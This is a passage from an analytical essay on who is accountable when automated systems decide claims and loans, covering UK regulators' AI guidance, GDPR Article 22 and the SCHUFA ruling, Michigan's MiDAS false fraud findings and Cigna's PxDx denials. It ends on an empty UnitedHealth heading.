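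Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that managers must consider what a new AI tool is for and what it depends on, take care over testing and approval, and evaluate how well it performs in practice. For example, before launch, the head of claims at the insurer with 95,000 routine claims might have handlers decide a batch of claims without seeing the software's answers, then compare their decisions with the software's. After launch, she might have them decide an audit sample of routine claims again each month. She could set an error rate at which the software must stop, and keep a record of what she did when errors rose. She would not have to read any claims herself, but she would need to know how often the software was wrong, which she could not learn from figures on processing speed or the exception queue.

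It is less clear which manager must do all this. The FCA and the PRA have resisted calls for a dedicated senior manager for AI. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls, but the heads of lending, claims and complaints remain responsible for what happens to their customers. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that any of them could escape responsibility by blaming the technology or risk department. At TD Bank, the head of the US anti-money-laundering programme took roughly that view of her monitoring software.

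Even a careful manager may not know whether she is personally culpable when an AI tool causes harm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the hypothetical example of a manager who approves a tool that tested well, after hearing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts customers' wait for an answer from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

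I would expect much to depend on how and when she found out about the 5%.

At the insurer, 5% of the routine stream would be 4,750 claims a year. A manager who learned of the failures from a sample in the first month and suspended the tool would have a much better defence than one who learned of them from a newspaper two years later, even if both had approved it on the same evidence.

### What the UK authorities published in 2026

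On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm.

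Later that month the FCA began consulting on how AI could change retail finance by 2030, in a review led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked for more clarity on how the senior managers rules apply to specific uses of AI. Some of its members saw value in non-binding examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

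*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, sets out five levels of autonomy based on what is left for people to do. The examples from a claims department are illustrations.

| Level | Division of work | In a claims department |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | A handler asks for a summary of the builder's estimate |
| Collaborator | A person and AI plan and act together | They work through the assessment jointly |
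| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends; a person decides | AI suggests paying in part, and the handler decides |
| Approver | AI prepares an action; a person authorises it | AI prepares the payment, and the handler releases it |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits; a person monitors outcomes | AI pays and refuses claims, and a manager watches the results |

In these terms, people are consultants or approvers for the exception queue and at most observers of the routine stream. If an insurer described its process by what its handlers do, the description would be accurate only for the 5% of claims that reach them.

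No firm told Mills that the regime's model of accountability should change, and he agreed that it still applies, but he expected it to become harder to use. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the review's warning that demonstrating accountability may become more complex towards the approver and observer levels. Firms and individuals nonetheless "remain accountable for outcomes", even where they do not directly control how a model behaves. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) adds that opaque decisions and drift in model performance could make it harder for the regulator to identify who was responsible in practice, and for managers to show that they had meaningful control.

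Mills did not treat a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself. Freshfields explains that he questioned whether reviewers can really challenge the software. To do so, reviewers need the right information and the ability to interrogate its outputs. Firms would have to decide where they need human approval, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. They might automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and keep stronger human controls over high-value actions and those with serious consequences for customers.

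Reversibility is a less reliable guide than it looks. An insurer can reverse a wrongly refused claim by paying it, but only if someone discovers the mistake. A decision that is easy to reverse in principle may therefore be permanent in practice, and this is most likely in routine cases. Mills's call for live monitoring of models, rather than validation only at launch, partly addresses the problem. But software that monitors drift mainly detects changes in a model's behaviour, so a model that has misread the same policy clause since its first day will appear stable.

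The review did not change any rules. After it was published, A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the regime to stay the same and clarification to follow.

The FCA provided some clarification on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practices from its supervision and its work with firms. The document covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Latham expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples.

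David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the paper shed little light on what the regulator expects. That uncertainty could be expensive, since lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* that the FCA is ready to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers AI agents, which can move money or arrange borrowing on a customer's behalf. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build the system or buy it. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress.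 According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate FCA guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate to an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance.

Rundle's criticism has some force, because the regime sets no minimum sample and no maximum error rate. A head of claims must decide how many routine claims to recheck, and may learn whether it was enough only if the regulator investigates. But a fixed number would suit some firms badly, and a manager who had rechecked a prescribed 1% of claims could say she had done her duty, whatever the sample showed. Worked examples of adequate and inadequate checking would avoid that problem and still give managers something to compare their own checking with.

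Banks already have somewhat more guidance. The PRA's detailed expectations on managing model risk have been in force since May 2024, and Addleshaw Goddard, in a table of regulators' positions, describes them as having "enforcement bite". They include independent validation and continued monitoring of models' performance, though they are aimed mainly at larger banks.

### What the court decided in SCHUFA

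Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

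The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes. In the SCHUFA case, the person who might have confirmed the result did not work for the company that produced the score.

A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score estimating how likely OQ was to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret for commercial reasons. It also said that it only supplied information to companies, which made the lending decisions themselves. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no further action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

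On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

Under a narrower reading of Article 22, OQ could have asked both SCHUFA and the lender for an explanation and received none. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision to explain, while the lender, which had made the decision, would generally not know how the score was calculated. The ruling closes this gap in the law by applying Article 22 to the company that has the information.

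The court did not say that every score is a decision, or how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as one. It also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception, which the Wiesbaden court had seriously doubted.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the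 competing interests.

### A lender whose staff see only borderline applicants

Suppose a lender in the EU receives 10,000 applications for small loans and buys a score for each. Software approves applicants with high scores and refuses those with low ones. The cases in between are decided by employees, who can see the scores.

| Score | Applications | Who decides | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
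| High | 6,000 | Software approves | Solely automated |
| Middle | 1,000 | An employee | Depends on how strongly the employee draws on the score |
| Low | 3,000 | Software refuses | Solely automated |

Article 22 most clearly covers the 3,000 refusals, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender needs one of the three exceptions, and after SCHUFA the agency probably needs one too, since its score determined the outcome. The 6,000 approvals also have legal effects, because each creates a debt. But applicants who get the loan they asked for have little reason to contest it, and a loan that should not have been made may be discovered only when the borrower stops paying.

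SCHUFA matters most for the 1,000 borderline applications. If employees almost always follow the score, it may legally count as the decision, even if an employee signs each one. Following it in 970 cases would look bad for the lender but would not be conclusive, because careful employees would often agree with an accurate score. A better test would be to give 100 of the applications to employees who cannot see the score. If their decisions match what the score suggests in 95 cases, it probably has little influence on their colleagues, but if only 70 match, their colleagues are probably deferring to it.

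Whatever the result, it does not affect the other 9,000 applications. Article 22 applies to individual decisions, so the lender cannot cite 1,000 careful reviews as evidence that people are involved in its lending generally.

### Article 22, the UK's 2025 Act and the EU AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, and would clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would find the contract exception easier to use, but would still have to provide human intervention on request.

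A newer EU directive on consumer loans, which applies from 20 November 2026, avoids the argument about the word "solely". If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation and for a person to review both the assessment and the lending decision. Borderline applicants have these rights even if an employee took a real part in the original decision.

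The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. GLACIS (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

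The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although UK courts do not have to follow EU judgments made since the end of 2020. In the ICO's hiring example, the decision of a manager who goes by a low score and clicks would still fall under the rules for solely automated decisions. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

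The UK approach has the advantage of giving lenders less reason to employ token reviewers. A lender that can lawfully let software decide ordinary applications can be open about doing so and use its staff where they make a difference. It also has less legal pressure to involve a person in those applications until somebody complains.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness and to price life and health insurance. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

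The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, whereas some American rules require a clinician to make any decision to deny health cover. A lender could comply with Article 14 while software decided most applications, provided the people overseeing the system could understand and control it.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for credit scoring and similar uses until 2 December 2027.

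### Who has a reason to check routine decisions

Data protection law relies heavily on the people affected to notice mistakes. An applicant who suspects one can demand an explanation and a human review, which is an improvement on OQ's position before the judgment. But these rights, like an insurer's appeals process, do nothing about mistakes that nobody suspects. Mills expects AI to help consumers prepare complaints, but warns that it could produce large numbers of poor ones. Firms may then find it harder to pick out the complaints that reveal a fault.

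The GDPR's preamble says that organisations should correct the causes of inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors in automated profiling, and the Court of Justice cited this in SCHUFA. This gives lenders a general reason to check routine decisions. But Article 22 can give them a reason to spend staff time on borderline applications instead, because genuinely reviewing one may take that decision outside the article. Auditing a sample does not change the legal status of any decision outside the sample, even though the lender could learn far more about its errors from the same amount of staff time.

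UK financial regulation gives senior managers a stronger reason to check the cases AI decides, because it combines personal responsibility with the Consumer Duty. The Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, monitor their outcomes and put problems right, including for customers whose cases no employee has seen. A senior manager who never checks those customers' outcomes will find it difficult to show that she took reasonable steps.

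A firm could monitor outcomes badly, by counting complaints and timing its answers to applications, neither of which shows whether the answers were right. A manager might also worry that a sample will provide evidence against her, as the threshold tests did against Merrill, but under the reasonable-steps test she would also have to explain why she chose not to look. The larger weakness is that regulators usually have to discover a breach before they can ask what the manager did to prevent it, and they have fined few senior managers under the regime.

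Individual rights and managerial responsibility can reinforce each other once someone finds an error. Suppose a UK applicant contests a refusal and the reviewer finds that the software confused two people with the same name. Data protection law gives the applicant a way to get the decision corrected. The head of lending now knows about a fault that may have affected other people, and if she leaves their refusals in place, she will have trouble arguing that she took reasonable steps.

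## Michigan's unemployment claims: false fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan let unemployment claimants appeal if the state accused them of fraud, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to flag suspected fraud, decide whether claimants were guilty and start collecting penalties. The state later rechecked the findings from this period that nobody had appealed, including some made by the software alone and others in which staff had played a part. Comparing the two groups gives a rare, though imperfect, view of how much difference the staff made.

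### How the software found fraud

Under Michigan law, a claimant committed fraud only by intentionally making a material misrepresentation or omission that caused an overpayment. MiDAS could not assess intent. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what MiDAS did instead.

MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers reported every quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A woman draws benefits in January, then earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned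 $100 in every week of the quarter, including the January weeks when she had no work.

When there was a mismatch or a former employer objected, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, none of which was that she had met the conditions. Fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, turned her response into a decision.

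| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else had reported or filed for her | Fraud |
| One of four answers about misunderstandings or late payment | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post | Fraud |

MiDAS could still find fraud if a claimant denied intentional deception in the first question but chose the wrong answer to the second. Only the answer "Other" sent the case to a person. MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as proof of intent, and the US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it reviewed had been decided this way. A system designed to abstain when it lacked information would have sent the cases without replies to a person as well.

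The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and usually four times for larger amounts, plus interest of 1% a month. Most states charged penalties of 10 to 15%, according to testimony Batchelder cites. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits that followed, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software issued a demand for payment, and the agency could then seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

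CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that managed the project, recommended automation partly to change the agency's culture, in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the consequences too harsh.

### Reconciling the error rates

The state first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made automatically. Reviewers upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, or 93%, which is the best-known figure (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then turned to findings with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final totals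 that August.

| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | 22,427 reviewed, 93% reversed | 14,454 reviewed, 47.5% reversed |
| Final totals, August 2017 | 40,195 reviewed, 85% reversed | 22,589 reviewed, 44% reversed |

The final rates are lower because the agency reversed a smaller share of the findings it reviewed later. If the earlier results went into the final totals unchanged, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automatic findings and about 38% of those remaining with staff involvement. These figures are rough, since the agency seems to have changed its categories between counts. In May it counted about 28,000 findings with staff involvement, over 5,000 more than in August.

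Altogether, the state reversed 43,928 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Another 4,955 cases had already been through appeals. The 62,784 findings and these 4,955 cases total 67,739, one fewer than the number of fraud findings involving MiDAS that the state reported in the Cahoo case.

Some other published figures are harder to defend. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 12,000 more false findings than the state reversed. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings, or about 10,000, might have resulted from "auto-adjudication". That is a quarter of the 40,195 it later said the software had resolved. The agency was probably using a narrower definition, under which a case was not automatic if an employee acted on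 it at any stage.

The state said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A false finding would still have added an $8,000 penalty for someone who owed $2,000 because of an honest error.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

In the final figures, the error rate was 85% for automatic fraud findings and 44% for those involving staff. The difference may not be due to staff involvement alone, because cases were not assigned to staff at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases involving staff had also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who never replied were probably more common among the automatic findings, so the two groups differed in their evidence as well as in who decided them.

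The state's review method widened the gap. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, which made a high reversal rate among the automatic findings almost inevitable. The rule was reasonable, since silence does not prove intent, but it means the reversal rate measures how many findings lacked an adequate basis, not how many of the accused were honest.

A case could also count as having "staff involvement" if an employee had only clicked on a screen to record that no reply had arrived. Staff who made the final decision used the same logic trees as the software. In Cahoo's case, an examiner opened the investigation in May 2014 and the software sent the questionnaire. A year later, the agency found her guilty because she had not answered. Employees did much more in the case of Hyon Pak, another plaintiff. One of them swore that she had decided it on the information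 available, including an earlier finding of fraud. Because these cases differ so much, an average across them cannot show what meaningful human involvement would have achieved.

By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in cases with staff involvement. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals, or about 4,950 cases, which is a third of all the cases reviewed in this group. Reversals for other reasons made up another 13% of the cases reviewed.

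Staff had therefore largely relied on the software's faulty evidence. Automation bias may have contributed, but the result can be explained without it, because the agency had adopted wage averaging as a policy on CSG's recommendation and employees who accepted the averaged figures were following instructions. The software and the staff were likely to make the same mistake because they relied on the same rule, like the AI judges whose shared errors a second check would miss. After the Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not, so these reversals do not prove that the claimants had been out of work in the disputed weeks.

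Some errors were much easier to avoid. In 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In another 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the original decision.

### Why the errors took so long to surface

People whom the agency wrongly accused had good reason to complain, unlike people whose claims were wrongly approved. But MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so many of the people accused had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to watch for letters. The software mailed notices to their last known addresses or, if they had chosen electronic messages, sent a generic email that told them to check their online account and did not mention fraud. Letters often came back undelivered, and the agency did not update its records or look for current addresses.

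Even a claimant who opened the questionnaire might not have understood what was at stake, because it referred to "a question of eligibility" and did not explain why the agency suspected her. The state's Auditor General found that over 90% of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered. But bad notices do not explain every missed deadline. Someone checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents.

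Many claimants discovered a finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The notices did not tell them that they could appeal late if they had a good reason. Appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud findings. The Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had affirmed computer-determined fraud in just 8% of appeals alleging misrepresentation.

The administrative judges hearing these appeals had noticed problems more than a year before the agency switched off automatic findings. In April 2014, one of them threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. Kester had correctly reported quitting his job, but the software had apparently not used his report. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes similar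 rulings and evidence that the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved records from its old computer. In another case, a claimant had faxed the form back, but MiDAS could not read scanned documents. Each ruling corrected one person's record, and the software kept applying the same rules to everyone else.

The agency also had fewer people who might have spotted a pattern. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes that the state laid off many staff in favour of computerised processes. Those who remained eventually recognised that something was wrong, which required knowing how cases usually ended. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, testified that she stopped the automatic findings after employees told her that MiDAS was treating problems such as late filing as fraud, when they normally led to an overpayment decision at most.

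The agency had a financial reason not to check its fraud findings closely. Its penalty and interest fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of that growth came before MiDAS, and the figures do not show that officials kept false findings in place for the money. But the incentive was the reverse of TD Bank's, where a false alarm used up an analyst's time. In Michigan, a false fraud finding could bring in four times the disputed benefits.

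Pressure for a full review came largely from outside the agency. In November 2015 the Department of Labor concluded that the agency's practices violated federal law. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, requested the first review, then pressed the state to recheck the remaining findings. The federal government could have withheld $100 million if Michigan had refused to re-examine the cases, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016). Some claimants had also faced criminal charges, and in July 2017 the state dropped those against 186 people, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

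### What the state paid

Claimants first sued state officials in April 2015, in a federal case called *Zynda*, which settled in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the settlement's terms. The agency agreed to send fraud notices by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

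After its review, the state set out to refund $20.8 million. In 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people who had not claimed their share, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds did not cover other losses people suffered after the state took their money, such as foreclosures and bankruptcies.

Claimants sought compensation for those losses in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek money damages from the state for violating the due-process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. Because the claim was against the agency itself, claimants did not have to prove which official was at fault. The case settled for $20 million, shared among about 3,000 people, and the Court of Claims approved the settlement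 in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The average share was less than $7,000 before any legal fees, and the approval came more than eight years after the agency stopped making automatic findings.

### Whether the software suppliers were liable

In *Cahoo*, a separate federal case, claimants sought damages from the companies and officials behind MiDAS. They sued under Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state.

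The plaintiffs sued three companies. The court dismissed the claim against SAS Institute because neither the company nor its software had been involved in the plaintiffs' injuries, according to BSP, the law firm that represented SAS. CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, both argued that the agency had made the decisions and that they had not caused the harm.

In March 2021, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled in his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that both companies must face trial. He held that a supplier could be liable if the agency's faulty decisions were a foreseeable result of the supplier's work, even if the agency had the final say. CSG had recommended wage averaging and helped write a specification calling for the system to decide cases "without staff intervention". It had also recommended a clearer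 questionnaire, which the agency did not adopt, but this did not cancel out its other advice.

Lawson found FAST's argument stronger, because the company might have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and had promised that it would comply with state and federal law. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but Lawson rejected that defence, partly because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

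The ruling allowed a jury to decide whether the suppliers were liable. Their potential liability had already shrunk in December 2020, when Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent about 67,000 people because claimants had received different notices, staff had been involved in their cases to different degrees, and the consequences had varied. He thought that people accused solely because they had not replied might have formed a suitable class, but the bankruptcies of the plaintiffs in that position created complications. After he dismissed Pak's claim, four plaintiffs remained, and their claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in June 2023.

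### Why the officials escaped liability

Under Section 1983, officials are liable only for their own conduct, so claimants had to connect each official to a particular failing. Lawson dismissed the claims against three managers who worked on collections, bankruptcies and criminal investigations, because there was no evidence that they had helped create the faulty process. One of them had no power to stop collections.

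Clayton Tierney, the official with the most responsibility for the project, was already out of the case because the complaint contained almost no detail about what he had done. Moffett-Massey had become director after MiDAS was launched and had stopped the automatic findings, so Lawson did not hold her responsible for those. But he allowed claims over her role in approving the questionnaires, notices and logic trees. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy group, had advised against the logic trees but still faced claims over the forms.

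The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in June 2023 and gave both officials qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate clearly established law. In 2019 the same court had let the case proceed on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. But by 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits. The state had taken their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. The majority found no earlier case that clearly established such a process was inadequate, and did not decide whether the process was unconstitutional.

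Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the injury occurred when the agency found the plaintiffs guilty, so a later chance to appeal could not cure it. The majority agreed that letting a computer program make findings about a person's intent "does not make sense", but said it would have reached the same result if employees had run the whole process.

The public therefore bore the traceable cost, through refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement. The state reassigned Moffett-Massey from director to special projects in January 2017. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a regulator could have asked whether she took reasonable steps to find out how often the software was wrong. *Cahoo* instead depended on whether earlier judgments had given her fair warning.

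### Requiring a person to verify fraud

Since August 2015 the agency has required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The legislature then passed House Bill 4982, which prohibited the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified discrepancies. The bill also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%, according to Kohl. Federal guidance from November 2023 prevents states from using such systems to make determinations without human review.

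These rules would have stopped the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone, but not necessarily the other 22,589, which involved staff and about 10,000 of which the state reversed. An employee could have satisfied a bare requirement for human review by following the same logic tree to confirm an averaged wage. The *Zynda* settlement dealt with that problem more directly by requiring wage records that showed which weeks a claimant had worked.

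## Health insurers: software approves, a clinician must deny

American health insurers work under rules much like the one Michigan adopted after MiDAS. Many federal and state rules let software approve a treatment but allow only a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, to deny it on medical grounds. In class actions against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, the central question is how much that clinician has to do.

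### From a doctor's request to a payment

After a patient has a scan, the clinic sends the insurer a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Software checks that the plan covers the patient and the procedure, that the clinic has not billed twice and that the codes are consistent. If the claim passes these checks, the software pays it without anyone reading it. With prior authorisation, the doctor asks before treatment whether the plan will pay. Insurers also review care in progress, for example to decide whether to keep paying for a patient's stay in a nursing facility.

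Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF. In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% reported using AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorisation.

The rules requiring a clinician to make denials mostly concern medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this treatment. An insurer can also deny a claim because a code is invalid or the plan excludes the service. State laws on AI do not necessarily cover those administrative denials, so software may still be able to issue them alone.

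Lawmakers have good reasons to treat approvals and denials differently. When software wrongly approves a scan, somebody overpays, but a wrongful denial may leave the patient without the scan, and a payment months later may not undo the harm. Insurers also have more reason to catch wrongful approvals, which lose them money, than wrongful denials, which save them money unless the patient appeals. Requiring clinicians to sign every approval would make patients with straightforward requests wait longer for no benefit.

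Under these rules, automatic approvals are the routine cases and proposed denials are the exceptions that clinicians decide, so most unseen errors should be improper payments. Many large employers bear the cost of such errors because they insure their own staff and hire an insurer only to process the claims. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026 over claims it had allegedly approved improperly. The article does not attribute the approvals to software, but patients have no reason to report a wrongly approved claim, whether software or a person approved it.

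### Cigna: 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were denying claims in bulk with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Patients sued that July. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) summarises their case. The patients allege that PxDx picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that doctors then deny hundreds or thousands of claims at a time without opening a patient's file. They also allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

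At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for a single doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. If the figures are right, Cigna must have staffed the process on the assumption that doctors would not read the files, because a few careless doctors could not account for so many denials at that speed.

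A denial can be correct even if the review was very short. If Cigna covers a test only for certain conditions and the claim lists none of them, a doctor may have little to consider. But the clinic may have entered the wrong code, or the patient may have an unusual need that is described only in the file, and a doctor who never opens the file will miss both.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations about bulk denials and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It said it had used PxDx to facilitate payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

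In his 31 March 2025 ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, Judge Dale Drozd found that Cigna had never used PxDx to review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. The plaintiffs offered no evidence for their allegation that Cigna routinely concealed its use of the system. One of the three had received an administrative denial because a billing code was "missing or invalid". Even people who sue over a denial evidently find it hard to tell what process produced it.

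Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Two claims survived for the other plaintiffs. One, under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that Cigna let PxDx deny claims that state law required a competent licensed physician to decide. The other alleges that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty to plan members, based on its own policies, under which a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret those policies as permitting PxDx, but Drozd considered that interpretation an abuse of discretion. He wrote that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" does not satisfy the plan, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper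 claim denial lawsuit*.

That ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and no court has yet established how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a parallel class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. An earlier order set the California trial for 30 November 2027.

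### UnitedHealth: a predicted date for leaving care

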